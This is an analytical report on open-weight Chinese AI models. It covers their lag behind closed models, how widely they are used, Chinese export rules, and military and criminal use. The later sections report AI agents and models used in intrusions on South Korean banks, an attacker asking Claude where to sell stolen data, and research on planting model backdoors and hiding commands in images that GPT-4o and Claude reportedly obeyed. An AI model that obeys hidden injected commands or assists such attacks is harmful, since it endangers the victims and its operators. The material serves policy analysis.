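| Date | Source | Models compared | Ability tested | Lag (months) |
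|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | General (ECI) | 3 |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese and American | General (ECI) | 7, average since 2023 |
| April 2026 | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | General | 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed | General (ECI) | 4 |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Open and closed | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
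| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | General | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

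The October figure looks worse for open-weight models than others' claims about GLM-5.3. Z.ai said the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The House committees' November report claimed that GLM-5.3 matched a restricted American model five months later.

The House committees' estimate of five months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven may describe the same gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier, or late March to April. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, appeared in April. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, between four and five months later. The two estimates would largely agree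 if Epoch AI counted back from October and the House committees counted back from GLM-5.3's release.

### Kimi K3

K3 is the best example of how much the gap varies between tests. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of front-end coding tests. Raschka put it 95 days behind the frontier, level with a model from April 23, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But British and American government evaluators found its hacking skills far below the frontier.

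*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests, one of which was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 41 such flaws and awards credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the stage of running the attacker's code, while the best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

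In the second test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so six or seven times in ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, however.

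The evaluators called these results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models. The simulated network has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

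The size of the score gap on ExploitBench is a poor measure of how many months K3 trailed the frontier. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier that month, GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, only about eight points above K3's score. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills CAISI had judged similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. K3 therefore probably falls between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which would make it three to six months behind when its weights were released. This estimate is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports, but it suggests that K3's lag in hacking was at most a few months longer than its general lag. The score gap was so wide because closed models had improved so much in those months.

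### Why the estimates disagree

Public tests can overstate a model's ability because their questions and answers circulate online, and a developer may train on them by accident or on purpose. This is known as contamination. An analysis on the internet forum LessWrong estimated that open-weight models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding skills between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private programming test.

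CAISI also ran SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test made from real bug reports on the programming site GitHub. The scores are in percent.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and five times on the private one. Contamination would produce this pattern, but it doesn't explain why the odds for Opus 4.8 were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Perhaps Opus 4.8 was trained on just as many of the public answers. Or the two tests may measure different skills, since PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another language, which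 takes longer than fixing a bug. A model that makes more mistakes as tasks get longer would do worse on PortBench even if it had never been trained on the public test.

Outside tests sometimes support Chinese developers' claims. GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

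Release dates are another source of disagreement. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which comparisons of released models leave out. Evaluators also differ on what counts as released. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, while CAISI's comparisons include Mythos Preview. Moonshot's K3 was in use for eleven days before its weights came out, so an analyst interested in Moonshot's ability would date the model earlier than one interested in what anyone can download.

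A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get good work out of it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a special prompt from Z.ai, and the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop that large could easily be the difference between matching one closed model and matching an older one. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Users can also train an open-weight model further for a particular job, which standard tests don't capture.

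Most tests give every model the same number of tokens, even though prices differ widely. At advertised prices, one run of The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs help if the model fails at random, but not if it stalls at the same step every time. CAISI found that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

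### Whether uneven skills are a sign of distillation

K3 is close to the frontier on general tests but well below it in exploit development. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain the gap. American companies try to block requests for hacking help, so a developer who relied on their models would find it harder to collect examples of attacks than of web pages. Long attacks also require a model to recover from its own mistakes, which is harder to learn from a teacher model's text.

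An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had the same profile as K3. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, trailed GPT-5 by 16 points on graduate-level science questions and 24 on Cybench, while Moonshot's K2 Thinking trailed it by 3 and 34. K2 Thinking was therefore more uneven, and not all open-weight models share that pattern. Size may explain part of the difference, since K2 has about a trillion weights, many times more than gpt-oss, and large models store more facts.

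GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for the other explanation, that developers work on the skills they care about. Z.ai trained it specifically for security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and announced it three weeks after the evaluators published their results for K3. The company held back the weights for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking skills. KrASIA describes GLM-5.3 as an existing model improved through longer and more realistic software engineering practice. If one Chinese laboratory could catch up so much this way within two months of GLM-5.2's release, K3's weakness may only mean that Moonshot had other priorities.

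According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for the model's results is that Z.ai, which has worked on the GLM series since 2021, is very good at developing models. Distillation may still have mattered, since U.S. agencies also accuse Z.ai of using American models' outputs. CNAS concedes that an uneven profile of skills can't settle the question alone. A better test would look for skills that American companies let their models demonstrate but that have little commercial value. Distillation could pass on those skills, while a developer following its own priorities would have little reason to train them.

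### What a lag in months can hide

A constant lag doesn't mean a constant gap in ability. The American evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon of closed models doubles every $d$ months and open-weight models follow the same path $L$ months later, the closed models' horizon is longer by a factor of

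$$R = 2^{L/d}$$

METR previously estimated the doubling time at about seven months, as *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* mentions. In November 2026, it estimated 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The table shows the factor $R$ for each doubling time.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
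|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Open-weight developers would therefore have had to cut a four-month lag to about two months just to keep the ratio the same. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag may be an example. It is shorter than the lag of most earlier models, but at the current pace it corresponds to about the same ratio as four months did before.

As the best models' time horizons lengthen, the gap in hours between them and the models that trail them grows, even if the ratio doesn't. When the best models had a time horizon of one hour, in early 2025, a model four months behind at the old pace could handle tasks of about 40 minutes. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and a model four months behind at the current pace would reach about 12.5 hours. These numbers are illustrative because they assume that open-weight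 models improve in the same way as closed ones. A model that is weaker on long tasks than on short ones would be further behind.

UK AISI's finding that the cyber gap had narrowed to between four and seven months needs the same caution. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November and February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. By July, Mythos Preview, the strongest closed model, had scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while GLM-5.2 had scored 21%.

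Whether to measure the gap in months or in capability depends on the purpose. UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. Months are the right unit for that purpose, and faster progress at the frontier doesn't give defenders more time. A company choosing between an American and a Chinese model needs to compare what each can do today. If its jobs take an hour and both models do them reliably, it doesn't benefit from the closed model's ability to work for 27 hours.

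## Why Chinese developers publish weights and how widely the models are used

Chinese laboratories publish models that are a few months behind the best closed ones. They have less to lose by giving away their weights than Anthropic or OpenAI would, because customers who want the strongest model will pay for Claude or GPT anyway. A Chinese developer therefore has to offer something else.

### Commercial reasons

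Open weights let companies use a model while keeping control of their data. Many American companies would probably refuse to send their customers' messages to an API in China. Alibaba can still reach these companies by publishing Qwen's weights, as it did with Airbnb. Foreign companies that host the models also supply the chips to run them, which helps developers like Moonshot that can't serve all their own users.

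Outsiders improve the models too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. Some of this is luck, since the best of thousands of attempts will tend to score well. The advantage also shrank as models grew, so Alibaba probably gains more from outsiders' work on its small Qwen models than Moonshot does from work on K3.

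Open weights also push prices down toward the cost of running the model, because hosts that sell access to the same published model compete with one another. Anthropic has to charge more than that to recover its research spending. A developer that publishes its weights can still sell its own hosted service, and the free weights help advertise it. MiniMax's revenue rose 283% in the first half of 2026, and its developer platform became its largest source of income, but its adjusted loss more than doubled, so the strategy has not yet made the company profitable.

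### What the Chinese government wants

Beijing favored open-source software long before DeepSeek existed. Jin and colleagues trace the policy from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, through the 14th Five-Year Plan, to the "AI Plus" policy of 2025, which called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. They find three aims in these documents: attracting more developers, shaping technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's cabinet, the State Council, has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

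The committee sees a plan to make other countries dependent. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also points to the heavy losses that leading developers can sustain with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. But the researchers' description of the strategy doesn't show that officials ordered it. The losses are weak evidence too, because American AI companies have spent years losing investors' money to win customers.

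Chinese officials give a different reason. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in an interview reported by the state news agency Xinhua that China wanted to encourage openness and sharing and to help developing countries build their own AI (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The government could sincerely want this and also welcome the influence it brings.

The companies seem to choose which models to publish based on commercial interest. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both closed and open-weight models, Potkin (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. Alibaba kept its largest 2025 model closed, although the government called for more open source that year. Z.ai and Moonshot, which had fewer customers to lose, became more open. State support makes publishing cheaper and politically safer, but companies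 still keep weights private when they expect to earn more that way.

American chip controls may have strengthened the case for openness. Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies programmers make of a software project to change it, around major U.S. policy events. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among those linked to China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those linked to the United States. Other events could also have contributed. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the chip controls of October 2022, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China, which gave Chinese programmers another reason to look for open alternatives. The researchers claim only that the pattern is consistent with an effect of the controls.

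### From a download to other products

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models and found that small ones, with fewer than 10 billion weights, accounted for about three quarters of downloads. Businesses fine-tune such models on their own records, and many don't disclose which model they started from. For example, Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, didn't at first say that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model.

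Developers can also use a published model's outputs to train other models, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta, and released both for free. By May 2026, the Qwen version had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1 itself, with 24.8 million, and the Llama version had 4.6 million.

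These smaller models bring advanced abilities to ordinary computers. Stored as compactly as K3, a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a top gaming graphics card, while K3 would need about 50 such cards. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year. The largest open-weight models have grown from R1's 671 billion weights to K3's 2.8 trillion and are too large for home computers, so keeping that pace depends on developers continuing to fit similar skills into much smaller models. Small models also recall less, so home users get frontier-level mathematics sooner than frontier-level breadth of knowledge.

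### Counting the users

Each of the usual measures of how much people use Chinese models misses something important. Except for the House committees' figure, the numbers in this table come from Lambert and Brand, who campaign for more American open-weight models.

| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads of major language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | How much anyone uses a model after downloading it |
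| Hugging Face downloads in the year before the House committees' November 2026 report | 41% | The same |
| New models adapted from major language models, February 2026 | 70% | Private versions and those that don't name their origin |
| Text processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | Closed models and companies that run their own copies |

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a program that fetches a small model for each automated test can add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model.

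China leads in downloads because of Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. All other Chinese models together had about 210 million, fewer than half as many as Meta's Llama. When Lambert and Brand sorted models into seven size classes, an American model had the most downloads in four of them, though two of those four were Llama models from 2024.

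The totals also depend on what people count. Lambert and Brand's figures give a Chinese share of 62% for the year to March 2026, compared with the 41% that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites from the House report. The House figure covers a later year and probably includes many kinds of model that Lambert and Brand left out, such as image generators. *Global Times* reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months of 2026, over three times the pace that Lambert and Brand recorded for February. Faster growth may explain only part of the difference.

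Because small models attract far more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of its size:

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads of model $m$ in the first $t$ days after its release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the same count for the tenth-most-downloaded model in size class $b$. A score above 1 therefore puts a model in the top ten for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days and 7.4 after 90. Users readily adopt a good American open-weight model when one is available in the size they need.

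The share of adapted models shows what developers build on. Qwen's share of new adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Lambert and Brand exclude adaptations with five or fewer downloads and identify the original model from a label the developer supplies. Airbnb's private version of Qwen wouldn't appear in this count.

OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models through one API, records how much text each model processes. Among the ten most popular open-weight models each month, the Chinese share of that text rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. This is the best of the three measures of actual use, but it leaves out closed models and less popular open-weight ones, so it doesn't show that Chinese models handle most of the AI work on OpenRouter, let alone in the world.

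Researchers also use Chinese models widely. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists mention them in papers at similar rates. U.S. patents, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies' lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of Chinese models. Timing may also contribute, because the U.S. patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and Chinese models overtook American ones only in 2025.

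### What Congress found at three companies

The House committees' investigation provides the most detailed public account of what such use involves. The committees chose Airbnb after its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They added Anysphere because of Composer 2, and they added DoorDash in July. They call the three companies illustrative, and the cases can't show how common the practice is.

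Airbnb depends on Qwen for routine work. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, IANS reports. DoorDash has used more models, but perhaps less intensively. Its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total may have been as little as $125,000.

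Businesses may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and ease of customization, the committees' chairmen acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Their November report adds that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, as Bot Mutiny notes. That ranking predates Amazon's Ergo, which came out eleven days after the report.

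### How dependent the users are

The committees fear that American companies will build Chinese models into their products while the models are cheap and then find them too costly to replace when the terms change. The danger is small for models that companies have already downloaded. Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, and Airbnb can keep using it even if Alibaba changes the terms for later versions.

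Users of closed models are more at risk of suddenly losing access. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models, Potkin reports. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown would not have affected a company running its own copy of Qwen. The government later lifted the order for Fable.

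A Chinese developer can still stop providing upgrades. How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. At the pace METR estimates, the length of task the best models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. A programming tool built on a model that had stopped improving would soon lose customers to its rivals, but a model that summarizes support calls well today will do so just as well next year.

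A developer can also publish its next model under a stricter license, as some already do for large commercial users. But it can't charge a customer more than the customer would save by not switching to another model. The main evidence that switching costs are high is DoorDash's estimate that replacing one model would take six months, but the company also told the committees that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

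OpenRouter's records suggest that programmers switch models easily. Meta's share of the text processed by open-weight models there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the traffic by January. OpenRouter's customers only have to change the name of a model in their software, while DoorDash has to retest a whole system. Still, developers who adapt models could leave Qwen if a better one appeared. Llama was once their standard choice too, and they left it for something better within about two years.

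That condition partly supports the committees' argument. A company can move away from Qwen easily only if it has an alternative, and if Chinese models drove every American competitor out of the market, their developers could raise prices. The open-weight market isn't close to that point, since OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon all publish weights. Hidden origins are a more immediate problem. A business that bought Composer 2 before its origin became public couldn't have planned for the loss of Moonshot's upgrades, because it didn't know it was using a Moonshot model.

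### What Beijing may restrict

The upgrades could also stop if Beijing forbids them. In July, Potkin reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Her sources said the limits could cover both closed and open-weight models, but might apply only to future ones. Officials worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

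Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the government, more advanced technology would need a security review, and companies would have to keep the most sensitive models private or within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which shows official interest but not a decision to adopt the system.

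The rules that Beijing proposed on October 16 are much milder. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, including technologies for large models, AI agents and computing clusters (商务部, 2026). The draft exempts anything that developers have already published. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

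The restrictions cover models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to the financial news outlet Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). K3 is above that limit but is exempt because it is already public. R1 is only a third of the limit. A size limit is a crude way to control capability, because developers can distill much of a large model's skill into a small one. The separate rule on finding vulnerabilities could cover smaller models, including successors to GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports.

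Under the draft, a company could still publish a restricted model. 谢 and 黄 report that it would need a license, but the government would grant one automatically, almost as soon as the company applied. Selling access through an API or an app wouldn't count as exporting the model, and neither would providing small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count. So Moonshot would face more scrutiny if it privately supplied a large model to one American company than if it published the same model.

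Even if licenses are automatic, the government would know about each large release in advance and could later make approval harder without setting up a new system. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the rules. They must list the recipient, intended use and expected price on the registration form, though these details make little sense for weights that anyone can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, nineteen days after the requirement took effect, so registration hasn't stopped the release of top models.

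The ministry has also promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). If it keeps raising the size limit as models grow, the rules will apply only to a few of the newest models, and Beijing could delay the spread of China's best models by months without ending open release.

### How closing the models would change the gap

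A real ban on publishing China's best models would hurt users of open-weight models first, but American releases would limit the damage. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. If Chinese releases stopped and American developers stayed about six months behind, the best open-weight models would lag roughly twice as far as they do now. However, Ergo is the best recent American open-weight model, and earlier ones were often weaker.

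The gap between the two countries wouldn't change at first, but it could later widen or narrow. Moonshot would lose the foreign hosts that now serve its models and the outsiders who improve them. Smaller Chinese developers would lose free models to build on and distill, unless Beijing allowed the leading developers to share them at home. American companies would lose these models too. Anysphere would have needed a different starting point for Composer 2, and American researchers could no longer examine the newest Chinese designs.

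Stricter licenses would have less effect on capability. They could bring in money for chips, but probably not enough to matter much. If a thousand American companies each paid $1 million a year, Chinese developers would receive $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The developers would also lose some users to cheaper models, which would reduce the influence that the State Council wants.

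If Chinese companies kept more models closed, they would have to serve all the customers for those models themselves. Alibaba could do this more easily than Moonshot because it has its own cloud business. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training, so a company short of chips could earn more from a closed model and still fall further behind. Export controls therefore give Chinese laboratories a reason to keep publishing weights, though that reason will weaken as their supply of chips improves.

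## Military use, cyberattacks and the loss of safeguards

Armies and criminals can download the same open-weight models that companies such as Airbnb use. These models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so defenders can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. This protects a bank only if the bank installs the fixes. The lag makes no difference to an army that wants a model to summarize code or monitor social media.

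### Chinese military research

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026. It found that some had authors who worked for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or for state-owned defense companies. The table lists four of the projects.

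| Researchers | Teacher model | What they made |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police counterterrorism laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | A model trained on eight answers to each question, after people had corrected the weaker ones |
| A PLA unit, possibly in the Rocket Force | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Small models that summarize computer code about as well as their teacher |
| North University of China | Anthropic's Claude | A text classifier, proposed for monitoring social media |
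| A smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group | Apparently Chinese | A security model small enough to run inside street cameras and identify faces in poor light |

Cheung writes that distilled models are already in use or proposed for public security, military and cyber operations. The military papers, however, describe experiments and proposals, and researchers can publish a method that no unit ever adopts. The researchers also distilled old American models. A military laboratory that distilled GPT-3.5 could now download a much better model from DeepSeek without an OpenAI account. Cheung thinks the papers understate what the PLA can do today, because Chinese journals take a year or two to publish. That is plausible, but the same researchers may also have switched from American models to Chinese ones in that time.

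Cheung's argument cites some papers that don't support it. The title of one, from the University of Science and Technology of China, describes a way to plant a backdoor in a model that several parties train together, but Cheung presents the paper as an attempt to hide distillation. In another, researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed them. An enemy could exploit that weakness in a military system, but it is unrelated to distillation.

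CSET, a Georgetown research center, studied more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered the system or whether it worked. A DeepSeek-based system linked to the PLA's Unit 61716 would be closer to evidence of use, as would Russian use of Chinese models, a subject the Washington think tank CSIS has examined. But even a working military system built on DeepSeek would show only that DeepSeek's model is useful. Distillation would have contributed only if the model gained the relevant skill from the outputs of American models, which no outsider has been able to measure.

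The security company Deepwatch reports that hackers it suspects of working for the Chinese state attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to reason about each attack and Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, to carry out the commands.

Publishing weights probably gives the PLA little that it couldn't get anyway. Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian laboratories and the defense industry, and a company could give the PLA an unpublished model. Publication matters more to governments that have no leading laboratory. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with models on its own computers. OpenAI can ban people who ask ChatGPT for help with malware,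 like the Korean-language users in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), but a developer can't cut off users who run its model on their own computers.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole customer data from at least seven South Korean financial institutions. The thefts exposed the data of about 68,000 people and were the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 victims, Shinhan Bank 25,000, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) and other press reports. The data from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

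The American security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean banks to a server running ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defenses. A Chinese security engineer wrote ARTEX, which relies on outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-flash, along with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The attacker also asked Claude where to sell the stolen data.

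CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one session, someone had Claude Code draft a résumé for a 26-year-old educated in Guangdong province. The attacker's identity and the full extent of the thefts remained unconfirmed in October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

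The case gives a rough measure of how quickly a published model can reach criminals. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the attacker was using the model about a month later. But GLM-5.3 only supported the main model, which was a cheap one, and even DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro had done worse than a seven-month-old Claude model on UK AISI's long hacking test. The attacker got in through a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another. Open models trailing closed ones by several months gives targets like these little protection, because older models are good enough to attack them.

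It is less clear how much the open weights mattered. The attacker could have run DeepSeek's model on private servers or paid a company to host it. A hosting company could have noticed the attacks and closed the account, as the provider of a closed model could.

### More attacks, but few new methods

Attackers also used ARTEX against targets other than the South Korean banks. The FBI warned in November that criminals and governments had been using it since at least August against banks, government agencies, hospitals and energy companies. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub in October and denied responsibility for the crimes, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition still circulate. By early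 November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet (FBI alert reproduced in Salina Post, 2026, *FBI warning*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed hacking programs like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). According to the NCSC, AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are noisy and therefore easy to detect.

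None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Many organizations don't follow good practice, and they used to escape attack because nobody had time to look for their weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes. A known attack can also do more damage if a criminal can try it on a thousand companies instead of ten.

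The rise is recent, and its size is uncertain. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both observations could be correct if criminals are switching from manual methods to AI, because AI-assisted attacks could then rise sharply while the total number grows much less.

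The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders have AI too, but can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's server, but a bank that lets an agent shut down suspicious systems by itself risks closing its own payment service by mistake. Chismon doesn't think autonomous defenses are mature enough to rely on, and expects attackers to benefit more in the short term.

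### When a fix gives away the flaw

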